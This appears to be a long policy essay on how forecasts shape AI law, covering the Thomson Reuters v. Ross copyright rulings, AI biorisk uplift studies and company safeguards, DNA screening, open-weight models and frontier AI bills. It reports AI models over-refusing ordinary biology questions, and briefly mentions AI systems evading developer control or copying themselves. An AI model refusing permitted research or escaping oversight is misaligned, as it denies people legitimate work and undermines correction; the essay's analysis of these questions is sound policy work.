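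The dispute between Thomson Reuters and the startup Ross Intelligence is the main test of such a forecast for AI. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal search service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Ross wanted to build a search engine that would answer lawyers' questions with passages from judgments. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages that answered it well or badly, and based many of the questions on headnotes.

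In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas, sitting in a Delaware trial court, ruled that copying 2,243 of the headnotes was not fair use. He wrote that it didn't matter whether Thomson Reuters had trained its own search tools on the headnotes, because "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted in Sag 2025, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*). Sag, a copyright scholar, criticises Bibas for treating the fourth factor as more important than the others, but thinks the judge's finding of harm may be reasonable, since Ross set out to compete with Westlaw.

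Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that Ross lost on the market-effect factor partly because it hadn't shown that there was no potential market for training data. Fair use is a defence, so the copier normally has to prove it, and it is very hard to prove that a market will never develop. Judge Chhabria, by contrast, ruled against authors who had offered no evidence of a harm they might have claimed. Much therefore depends on which side a judge expects to produce evidence about the future.

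Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia. *Thomas Reuters Enterprise Centre GMBH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit's transcript of the June 2026 hearing, shows Judge Emil Bove asking about the market for AI training. Ross's lawyer, Mark Davies, replied that Ross was the only company that had used headnotes in this way, and that it would be circular to count its own idea as Thomson Reuters's lost market. He said that after any fair use, an owner could claim that it would have done the same thing. Bove pointed to some evidence that Thomson Reuters had tried similar things, and Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves added that the company had used headnotes to train a Westlaw search feature.

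The judges' questions suggest a sensible way to limit the forecast. An owner that has begun to use or license its work for AI has a better claim to a potential market than one that only says it might have done so.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the ruling for Thomson Reuters. It was the first US appeals court to decide whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Her opening summary rejects fair use because Ross aimed to be a direct competitor and used Westlaw's headnotes for a highly similar purpose. She doesn't mention a market for training data there. Judges who want to follow the decision without guessing about future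 markets can rely on the competition that had already happened, since Ross had advertised against Westlaw and some law firms had switched.

Montgomery-Reeves also stressed that Ross's system was not generative AI, because it only returned passages from existing judgments. That makes the case weak authority for either side's forecasts about novels. Ross offered lawyers a substitute for the service whose headnotes it had copied, whereas Llama has thousands of uses unrelated to the thirteen authors' books. Both sides still read the ruling as a sign of what is coming. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Dave Hansen, in Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), called the decision a disservice to fair use.

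In April 2026, the same court had found that the website UpCodes was probably protected by fair use when it republished technical standards that governments had written into building codes. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* attributes that result largely to the standards publisher's failure to prove that UpCodes had taken its market.

A forecast about licensing can also come true because judges believe it. If they rule that AI companies must pay for training data, a market will develop, but if they rule that companies can train on it for free, most will have little reason to buy licences. Some companies already pay, and the UK Government reports that the market is growing, though few details of the deals are public. These payments show that licensing is possible, but they are weaker evidence of what the data would be worth without the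 threat of lawsuits, because a company may buy a licence partly to avoid being sued.

### The video recorder

Film studios once made a prediction much like Chhabria's. In 1982 Jack Valenti, the head of their trade association, told Congress that the video recorder and the blank tape were "like a great tidal wave just off the shore". Universal and Disney had already sued Sony over its Betamax recorder, arguing that people who taped programmes would watch less live television, see fewer repeats and go to the cinema less often.

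The Supreme Court decided *Sony v. Universal* in 1984 by five votes to four. The majority held that copyright owners don't have to wait for actual harm, because that would leave them with no defence against predictable damage. For non-commercial copying, however, they must show "some meaningful likelihood of future harm". The studios' experts admitted that they knew of no harm so far, and the trial judge had found their predictions speculative. The Court ruled that taping a programme to watch it later was fair use.

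The studios correctly predicted that millions of people would buy video recorders, but they misjudged how this would affect their business. By the late 1980s Americans were spending more on renting and buying videos than on cinema tickets, and much of that money went to the studios. Technology forecasts in general have a similar record: predictions about a device have been more accurate than predictions about its economic effects.

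Slater and Sinnreich cite the video recorder and several other cases to argue against the theory of market dilution. A fifteenth-century friar in Venice complained that printers were flooding the market and driving out good writers, but printing created a much larger market for the books he admired. Hardcover authors feared cheap paperbacks but later earned money from paperback rights. A former chief economist of Spotify estimated that musicians released more music in a single day in 2025 than in all of 1989, yet investors pay rising prices for the rights to old hits.

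This history is a good reason not to presume harm, but Slater, a former Google policy director, and Sinnreich mostly chose cases in which the pessimists were wrong. The record companies' fear of digital copying, which led to the Audio Home Recording Act, was largely justified. An industry's prosperity may also hide individual creators' losses. Rising prices for Red Hot Chili Peppers songs are weak evidence of what an ordinary songwriter earns, and the fourth fair use factor concerns the particular works copied.

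The comparison also depends on whether creators can sell something to users of the new technology, and here generative AI looks more like file sharing than like the video recorder. Studios could sell films on tape to everyone who bought a recorder, so recorders increased demand for their work. At first, record companies had little to sell to people who were getting songs free online. Novelists could gain from AI if it makes translations and audiobooks cheap enough for books that never had them, or if AI companies pay to train on their books. But someone who asks a model for a romance in the style they like doesn't need to buy anything from a novelist.

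Slater and Sinnreich suggest that if AI books are poor, readers will value human ones more. That may be true, but only if readers can tell the difference before they buy. If the AI books are good, the argument fails, as Slater and Sinnreich partly accept when they say that good new works made with AI may legitimately compete with old ones.

### Would paying for training data prevent the benefits?

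AI companies make predictions too. In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI described the freedom to train on copyrighted material as a matter of national security. It wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Supporters of unlicensed training also point to the medical discoveries that better models may bring.

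Even if these forecasts are correct, they may not justify free copying. The relevant loss is the difference between what AI would achieve if companies could use training data for free and what it would achieve if they had to pay. Suppose better models would bring medical benefits worth $1 trillion, and negotiating licences would delay them by a month. At an interest rate of 4% a year, the delay would cost about $3 billion, or 0.3% of the total. Any deaths caused by the delay would be a further loss, but a much smaller one than losing the discoveries altogether. The full $1 trillion would be lost only if companies could never get the licences.

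AI developers can probably afford to license books. The Anthropic settlement comes to about $3,000 a book for roughly 500,000 books, though it was for past piracy and a licence might cost more or less. Meta's own forecasts, which came out in the *Kadrey* case, put its revenue from generative AI at between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. Even the lower figure is about 300 times the settlement. Judge Chhabria rejected Meta's claim that making developers pay would harm the public interest, reasoning that if the books are as necessary as the companies say, the companies will find a way to pay for them.

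Meta tried to license books but gave up because it was harder than it expected. Besides the price, someone has to find out who owns the rights to each book and negotiate with them. Licensing web pages would be far harder, because a leading model trains on billions of them and many were written by people whom nobody could trace. OpenAI's argument is much stronger for the open web than for novels or newspapers, whose publishers have lawyers and already sell licences. A rule could treat the two differently, for instance by requiring licences only where an organisation offers them for a whole class of works.

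The medical argument is also weak because much of the relevant data is free to use. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, learned from public databases that anyone may copy. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so a company can use the findings in a journal article even if it can't copy the text. General language models do learn useful skills from ordinary prose, and Chhabria accepted that they work better with more high-quality text. But lawmakers who mainly want medical discoveries can pass a narrower rule. Since 2014, British law has let people with lawful access to a work copy it for computer analysis in non-commercial research. Extending that exception to drug companies would serve medicine without letting anyone train a novel-writing model for free.

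Governments have another way to protect national security. Under a 1960 US law, when the government, or a contractor copying for it with its consent, uses a copyrighted work, the owner can claim money but can't get a court order to stop the copying. If the armed forces needed a model trained on every book in print, they could have one and pay for the books afterwards. The claim about China is harder to answer, because American companies that pay for data may fall behind Chinese companies that don't. How far behind depends on the price of the data compared with the cost of computers and staff, so a company that makes this argument should give those figures.

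Ross, a much smaller company, made the national security argument too. On 12 March 2026 it wrote to the Third Circuit about two court filings that Anthropic had made in a dispute with the Defense Department. Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reports that Ross said the filings confirmed that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security, because the government relies heavily on AI models. But Ross's product was a search engine for lawyers, and the case concerned a few thousand summaries of judgments.

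Ross didn't need the headnotes to write its training questions. At the June hearing, Montgomery-Reeves asked whether it could have written them from the judgments themselves, which are free, and Davies agreed that it could. Bibas had already distinguished the case from earlier ones in which programmers had to copy software to make their own products work with it. A ruling against Ross took away a shortcut but left the technology available. That answers Davies's claim, made at the start of the hearing, that the dispute called the core technology of the AI revolution into question.

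### Why Britain dropped its training exception

In December 2024 the British government proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. It preferred this to leaving the law alone, requiring a licence in every case, or allowing training without an opt-out. It expected the change to help the country compete for AI development while giving creators some control.

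Most of the 11,520 people and organisations that responded rejected the proposed exception with an opt-out. Writers, musicians and publishers said that it would reduce the value of their work and that opting out was impractical. Some AI companies and researchers also objected, because they doubted it would attract developers to Britain when other countries had looser rules. Many responses from creative groups copied or adapted template letters, so the total partly reflects how well those groups organised.

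In March 2026 the UK Government announced that the copyright exception was no longer its preferred option and that it wouldn't change the law until it was confident the change would work. Each step in the prediction that the exception would bring benefits was uncertain. The Government had limited evidence that copyright was holding back AI in Britain, and it was unsure whether a looser law would bring much investment or how much that investment would add to the country's security and prosperity. The effect on the new licensing market was also uncertain.

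Ministers applied the same test to section 9(3) and again found no evidence of a benefit. But requiring evidence before any change favours whoever gains from the present law. For AI training, that means copyright owners, because a company generally needs their permission to train a commercial model in Britain. A minister who believed the growth forecasts could fairly object that Britain might permanently lose AI companies with each year of waiting.

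The government did at least say that, while it waits, it will watch the American lawsuits, the EU's rules on disclosing training data, the licensing market and the technical tools that let owners control how AI systems use their work. Waiting probably does only modest harm, because developers can train elsewhere and sell the finished model in Britain. In 2025 the photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim in the English High Court that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training an image generator, because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in Britain. A stricter British law on training would therefore do little to protect British authors from competing AI books unless it also covered models trained abroad.

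## How have predictions about AI and biological weapons shaped policy?

People who want early rules for AI often mention biological weapons because nobody can undo the deaths if a government is too slow to prevent an engineered epidemic. By contrast, a government that is slow to change its copyright law can still change it later, and the losses in the meantime are mostly financial. The deadline for one of the best-known forecasts from this group has now passed.

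### Amodei's forecast

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI might soon allow many more people to carry out a large-scale biological attack. His *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) describes a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. Some steps in making such a weapon require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic found that the models of the time could supply some of this knowledge, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that models would supply all of it in two to three years, between July 2025 and July 2026, if developers didn't add safeguards.

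Amodei called this a straightforward extrapolation. He measured an AI system's power roughly by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the effectiveness of the algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two to five times a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming twice as efficient each year. Together, these rates imply growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or between 32 and 8,000 times over the period of his forecast. But these forecasts cover only what goes into a model. His conclusion about biological weapons also depended on Anthropic's study, and he offered senators its details only in private.

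Amodei asked Congress to protect chips and trained models from theft, require new models to pass safety tests before release, and fund research into testing. He accepted that strict tests might slow AI development substantially. Senators from both parties expressed alarm, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023), but Congress has not required the tests.

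### The first trials

To check a forecast like Amodei's, researchers have to measure uplift, or how much better people perform a task with AI than with other available help. Early papers often left out the comparison. In 2023 Emily Soice and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had students spend an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The researchers reported what the students learned but had no comparison group using a search engine. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, concluded that many studies were speculative or had weak methods.

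Two trials published in January 2024 compared people who had a chatbot and the internet with people who had only the internet. The RAND Corporation had 36 people plan a hypothetical biological attack in small teams, with each person working up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Some teams had one of two chatbots, but expert judges found no significant difference in how workable their plans were compared with the other teams' plans. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

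These results support the critics' view that the chatbots of 2023 added little to what people could already find on the internet. They are weak evidence against Amodei's prediction, which was about later chatbots. He had also described the 2023 ones as unreliable. Both trials also examined only written plans.

### Written tests and laboratory work

In 2025 researchers released the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to solve problems in virology experiments. Expert virologists, who could use the internet, correctly answered about 22% of the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%, better than 94% of the experts (METR, 2026). But it got more than half of the questions wrong, so someone who relied on it would have needed to know which answers to reject.

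Active Site, a nonprofit research group, then tested whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the eight-week trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading AI models with the safety filters off, and gave the other 76 access to the internet only. Participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus, and staff judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

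Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. AI users did better at one of these tasks, with 69% completing it compared with 55% of the others. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance but was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions.

Several things probably explain why models that beat experts on a written test helped novices so little. Experts write such tests and ask precise questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants also didn't always get the best out of the models. For example, 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for the model to examine, though using AI more didn't make people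 more successful.

AI seems to help much more when the whole task is done on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices did eight sets of such tasks, and those using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

### What the laboratory trial cannot exclude

Active Site chose the size of its trial expecting about 19% of people to finish the core tasks without AI and 40% to finish with it. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them. When Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. A tenfold effect is therefore very unlikely, but the trial can't distinguish between no effect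 and a doubling. A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had only ten participants and was even less conclusive.

The Active Site result also applies to models that are now old. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed one task in which participants had to choose the right materials, which takes only a computer, before starting the practical work. The original analysis found that 56 people with AI had requested the right materials and 12 of them (21%) had completed the task, which suggested that the main obstacle was a lack of practical skill. But the participants' notebooks showed that many had also requested the wrong materials and then used them. Only 29 had started the practical work with a plan that could have succeeded, and 12 of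 those (41%) completed the task.

The models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they conclude that a new trial might find more uplift. That is plausible, but better advice might not raise everyone's success rate to 41%, because the people who planned well may also have been better at laboratory work.

Experts disagree about how much would-be attackers' inexperience protects against biological weapons. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that people can learn basic laboratory skills in weeks, and that only expert judgement takes years. But about 93% of the internet-only group in Active Site's trial failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even though Active Site provided the laboratory and the materials.

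Novices may also be the wrong group to study, because people with some training can ask better questions and recognise bad answers, and so may benefit from AI sooner. In a trial Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a written planning exercise with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although judges found no plan fully workable. Nobody has yet published a trial of trained biologists using AI in the laboratory.

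### Estimates of the risk

Laboratory studies don't measure how many more people would die because of AI, even when they find a large uplift. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong forecasting records, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance of one in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

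Most participants didn't expect an AI model to match the top team until after 2030, but o3 already did when the researchers tested it. Taken literally, the experts' answers meant that the risk was five times what they had thought. Like the participants in the 2022 tournament, the experts had expected high test scores to come later than they did.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about Active Site's trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the predictions of 77 people for the three core tasks:

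| | Success with internet only | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

After learning the result of a laboratory trial of AI models, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Experts in an earlier study had estimated a fivefold increase in the risk, based on a high score on a written test by models of about the same generation. They probably took the score as a sign that novices would get real help in the laboratory. A government that had based a rule on the score alone would have acted on a much higher estimate than the later evidence supported.

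Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk by considering how many people could make a dangerous virus, how many would try, how many the authorities would stop, and how often an attack would start an epidemic. In one scenario, AI makes an additional 10% of science graduates able to make such a virus and also helps attackers plan. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the annual chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1%, because he expects the newly capable people to be less likely to try.

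That increase would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which Righetti equates with about $100 billion. But his range for the annual chance with AI is very wide, from 0.15% to 13%. The estimate depends heavily on the share of people who would try such an attack, which is largely a guess because almost nobody has attempted one.

### Was the forecast right?

Models' knowledge improved about as fast as Amodei expected. By April 2025, before the period his prediction covered, a model was outscoring most virologists on questions about their own work. He also made the stronger claim that AI would fill in *all* the missing pieces, but no public trial has shown this for novices.

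He also made the forecast conditional on a lack of safeguards, which developers did add, so the ordinary use of AI can't show whether he was right. Active Site's trial is a better check because it turned the safeguards off. Participants with AI did no better at the core tasks than those with only the internet. But the trial ended in August 2025, near the start of the period his forecast covered, and models improved a great deal before that period ended.

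There is less evidence about how people use AI. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that raised concerns about biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). The users were scientists, whereas Amodei had worried most that AI would make a wider range of people capable of an attack.

No large-scale biological attack with AI's help is publicly known. This is very weak evidence against the forecast, since such attacks would be rare even if it was right. If the annual chance of a major epidemic were 1.5%, the chance of three years without one would be 96%, compared with 99% at an annual chance of 0.3%. For the same reason, politicians can't use the absence of attacks to show that safeguards worked.

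Amodei didn't give a probability, so nobody can score his prediction of a "substantial risk" exactly. He seems to have been right about what models would know, but his prediction about what novices could do with that knowledge seems to have been too early, or is at least unproven. However, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons in 2025. The laboratory trial is evidence against a strong version of that claim for novices, but not for people with some training.

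### Stronger safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI

In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it knew whether the model was dangerous enough to require them. Its policy requires more protection once a model reaches certain capabilities, and it had started preparing the next level before any of its models needed it, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic later explained that it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop biological weapons. It tried to stop Claude from helping with long sequences of weapons-related work and made the model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic reserved the right to loosen the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

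OpenAI made a similar choice two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI admitted it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as though it could. It did the same with GPT-5 in August. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without such protections.

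Both companies reversed the burden of persuasion that OSHA faced in the benzene case by restricting their models because they couldn't show the models were safe. Such a rule is easier to defend when a company imposes it on itself and can undo it within days.

The trial result suggests that the companies may have acted earlier than they needed to, since participants used models including Opus 4 and, towards the end, GPT-5. If the biological forecast were wrong, protecting the weights would still be worthwhile, because thieves could use a stolen model for other crimes. The limits on biology questions would be harder to justify, since they have real drawbacks and their only benefit is to prevent biological misuse.

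AI models' refusals affect people doing ordinary research. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher and an expert colleague asked several models one question about a laboratory technique used to study patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The expert graded the answers from two open-weight models, which anyone can download, at 85%, and the answer from an older Claude model at 75%. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, covered hundreds of questions in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). It found that one Anthropic model answered about 37% of harmless biology questions in October 2026 and about 57% in early November.

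The break-even test from the payments example also applies here, with lives instead of dollars. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the leading companies' models would cause the 12,000 extra deaths a year that Righetti estimates, and that safeguards would prevent half of them. The safeguards would then save an expected 600 lives a year. If the models' refusals delayed medical research enough to cause more than 600 deaths a year, the safeguards would do more harm than good. Nobody has measured how many deaths such delays would cause, although an estimate would help companies decide how strict to be.

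Companies can keep the protection while hindering legitimate research less by letting verified researchers ask questions that other users can't. SecureBio recommends this for potentially risky topics and would restrict only the most dangerous ones for everyone. In its analysis *Risky Business*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI's precaution but asks how the company will vet researchers and how quickly it will detect misuse.

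### Screening DNA orders

Governments can also require checks outside the AI model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Some companies that sell it compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts considered a future in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make a dangerous virus. They put the annual risk of a major epidemic at 1.25%, but 0.4% if the law required screening and AI companies prevented users from getting around their safeguards. The experts judged the two measures together, so their answers don't show how much screening alone would reduce the risk.

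Screening is useful even if the prediction about AI is wrong, because it also stops people who don't use AI. Righetti estimates that, without extra help from AI, attacks by individuals or very small groups would cause about 2,000 expected deaths a year. If compulsory screening prevented 5% of them, it would be worth about $830 million a year at Righetti's value of about $8 million a life. If AI did provide the help he describes, screening would be worth about $5.8 billion a year. At the low end of his range without that help, 146 deaths a year, it would be worth about $60 million. A rule that cost $50 million a year would be worth more than it cost in all three cases, so legislators could adopt it without settling the argument about AI.

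US policy has nevertheless moved slowly. In 2024 the White House science office published a framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen their orders, but it didn't cover buyers without federal funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed that deadline. In September 2026 Gounder still listed DNA screening among the gaps in American protection, and noted that Anthropic had blocked the five cases voluntarily.

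If screening remains voluntary, a buyer can choose a company that doesn't screen. The experts' low estimate of 0.4% assumed that major economies would make screening compulsory, so one country acting alone would probably achieve less.

### Open-weight models

Refusals and account bans don't prevent misuse of a model that people can download, because users can remove its safeguards and run it themselves. Amodei warned senators in 2023 that even if responsible companies prevented misuse, attackers might adapt an open model once one was powerful enough. In the forecasting study, experts predicted that a package of measures, including a requirement to keep the most capable models closed, would bring the risk almost back to its starting level.

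In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US Commerce Department agency, examined whether the government should restrict open-weight AI models. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time, and recommended that officials monitor the risks and be ready to act. A year later the White House's AI Action Plan encouraged developers to release open models.

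A ban on open weights would be the hardest of the proposed measures to defend if the prediction about biology turned out to be wrong, because scientists, small companies and people who don't want to send their data to a large AI company would lose useful tools. The biology researcher whose question Claude refused would have had fewer other models to try. But if the prediction is right, releasing the weights is the most difficult mistake to correct, because nobody can recall the copies.

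A national ban would also have limited effect on the outcome, the fourth link in an argument from future capabilities. A Chinese company makes Kimi K3, one of the open models that scored 85% in the biology comparison. If Kimi K3 remains available, an American ban would prevent only the extra harm that a better American open model would cause.

Some developers use this reasoning to decide whether to release a model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan how to make a dangerous virus in a laboratory, with help from either the new model, Beam, or Kimi K3. Reflection relied partly on the result to judge how much risk releasing Beam would add. The company acknowledges that the trial involved few people and no laboratory work, and it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

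Comparing a new model with the best one already available makes sense for a single release, but the standard can loosen over many releases. If each of ten releases gave novices 10% more help than the last, every developer could call its own contribution small, yet the tenth model would give 2.6 times as much help as the model that preceded all ten. A regulator could prevent this by also comparing each model with what novices can do with the internet alone, as the better uplift trials do.

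Legislators who are unsure about the forecast could require this comparison before a developer publishes a model's weights, which is less restrictive than a ban. Researchers would get the model a few weeks or months late if the prediction is wrong, but the government would learn about the danger in time to prevent the release if it is right.

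## What part do predictions play in the regulation of frontier AI?

Lawmakers have proposed many rules for frontier AI, including compulsory tests before a developer publishes a model's weights. Most of these rules also cover harms outside biology, such as attacks on computer networks and AI systems that escape their developers' control. Hardly any of these harms had happened when California's legislature debated the first major bill in 2024, so its drafters had to describe them in advance.

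### Which capabilities did lawmakers expect?

That bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms." These included mass casualties caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes by a model acting with little human oversight, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers would also have had to be able to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

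The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. It would also have covered some modified versions that cost at least $10 million to modify, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. No model on the market in September 2024 was known to have used that much computation. The drafters were therefore predicting that companies would soon train models of that size and that such models might be able to cause a disaster. The first prediction came true early in 2025.

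Governor Newsom made forecasts of his own when he vetoed SB 1047. He warned in the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", and that the bill might hold back innovation. He did not object to acting early in principle, and Transformer quoted him at the time as saying that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

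Newsom's forecast about small models has not come true for the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking skills alarmed officials in April 2026, was one of the most capable models in the world. Even if he had been right, that would have been a reason to regulate more models or to test their abilities directly, but the veto left every model unregulated. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi criticised him for wanting rules on how people use AI, arguing that nobody could enforce such rules once a dangerous system existed.

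A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This includes only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The state can fine them but can't block a release, so the law does them little harm if the forecasts behind it are wrong. How well it works also depends on choices that officials make as they implement it, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines.

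New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union wrote its rules on "systemic risk" before either state acted. In the AI Act's introductory passages, lawmakers mentioned risks such as help with weapons, offensive hacking, control of physical systems, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's figure. The European Commission can change this threshold or add models that fall below it, and a developer can argue that its model poses no such risk.

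Congress had three main AI bills before it in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Measure | Main duties and powers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Reasonable care to prevent critical harms; ability to shut models down | Vetoed in September 2024 |
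| SB 53 (California) | Published safety plans; incident reports | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU systemic-risk rules | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | In force since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (Congress) | Independent evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Bill |
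| MONITOR Act (Congress) | Government approval before release | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act (Congress) | Binding standards; government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft |

The July version of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) used the same harm thresholds as SB 53, 50 people or $1 billion. Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it threatened harm on that scale, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

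The SAFE AI Act depends on the boldest forecast, that AI systems will do more and more of the work of building their successors. Because its sponsors expect this, they want the government to be able to limit how fast capabilities grow and to require human oversight of AI research. Many people in the industry share that expectation. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier, which asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have federal scientists track AI systems' ability to build their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. That would be useful even if progress turns out to be slow.

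Most parts of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. At the doubling time METR estimates, the rules would first apply to models that can handle tasks 32 times as long as today's models can. If the sponsors are right about the pace of AI progress, most of the rules would come late. However, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost immediately.

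### What do opponents predict?

Opponents of these rules most often predict that China would overtake the United States. The essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes this kind of argument while taking the dangers of AI seriously. It argues that if AI is unusually powerful, a country that slows its defensive work while its adversaries improve their attacks will be in serious trouble.

The size of that effect depends on the rule. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the best American models on sale. If regulators held each new American model for a month before release, the lead among public models would fall to two months and stay there, and the armed forces could use the new model in the meantime. A rule that made American research 10% slower would shrink the lead by 1.2 months every year and eliminate it in two and a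 half years.

The race argument is much stronger against limits on capability growth than against tests before release. Supporters of limits would have to persuade China to accept them too, or show that avoiding the danger is worth losing the lead. The argument is weakest if the danger is that people lose control of AI, because a country gains little by being the first to build a system it can't control.

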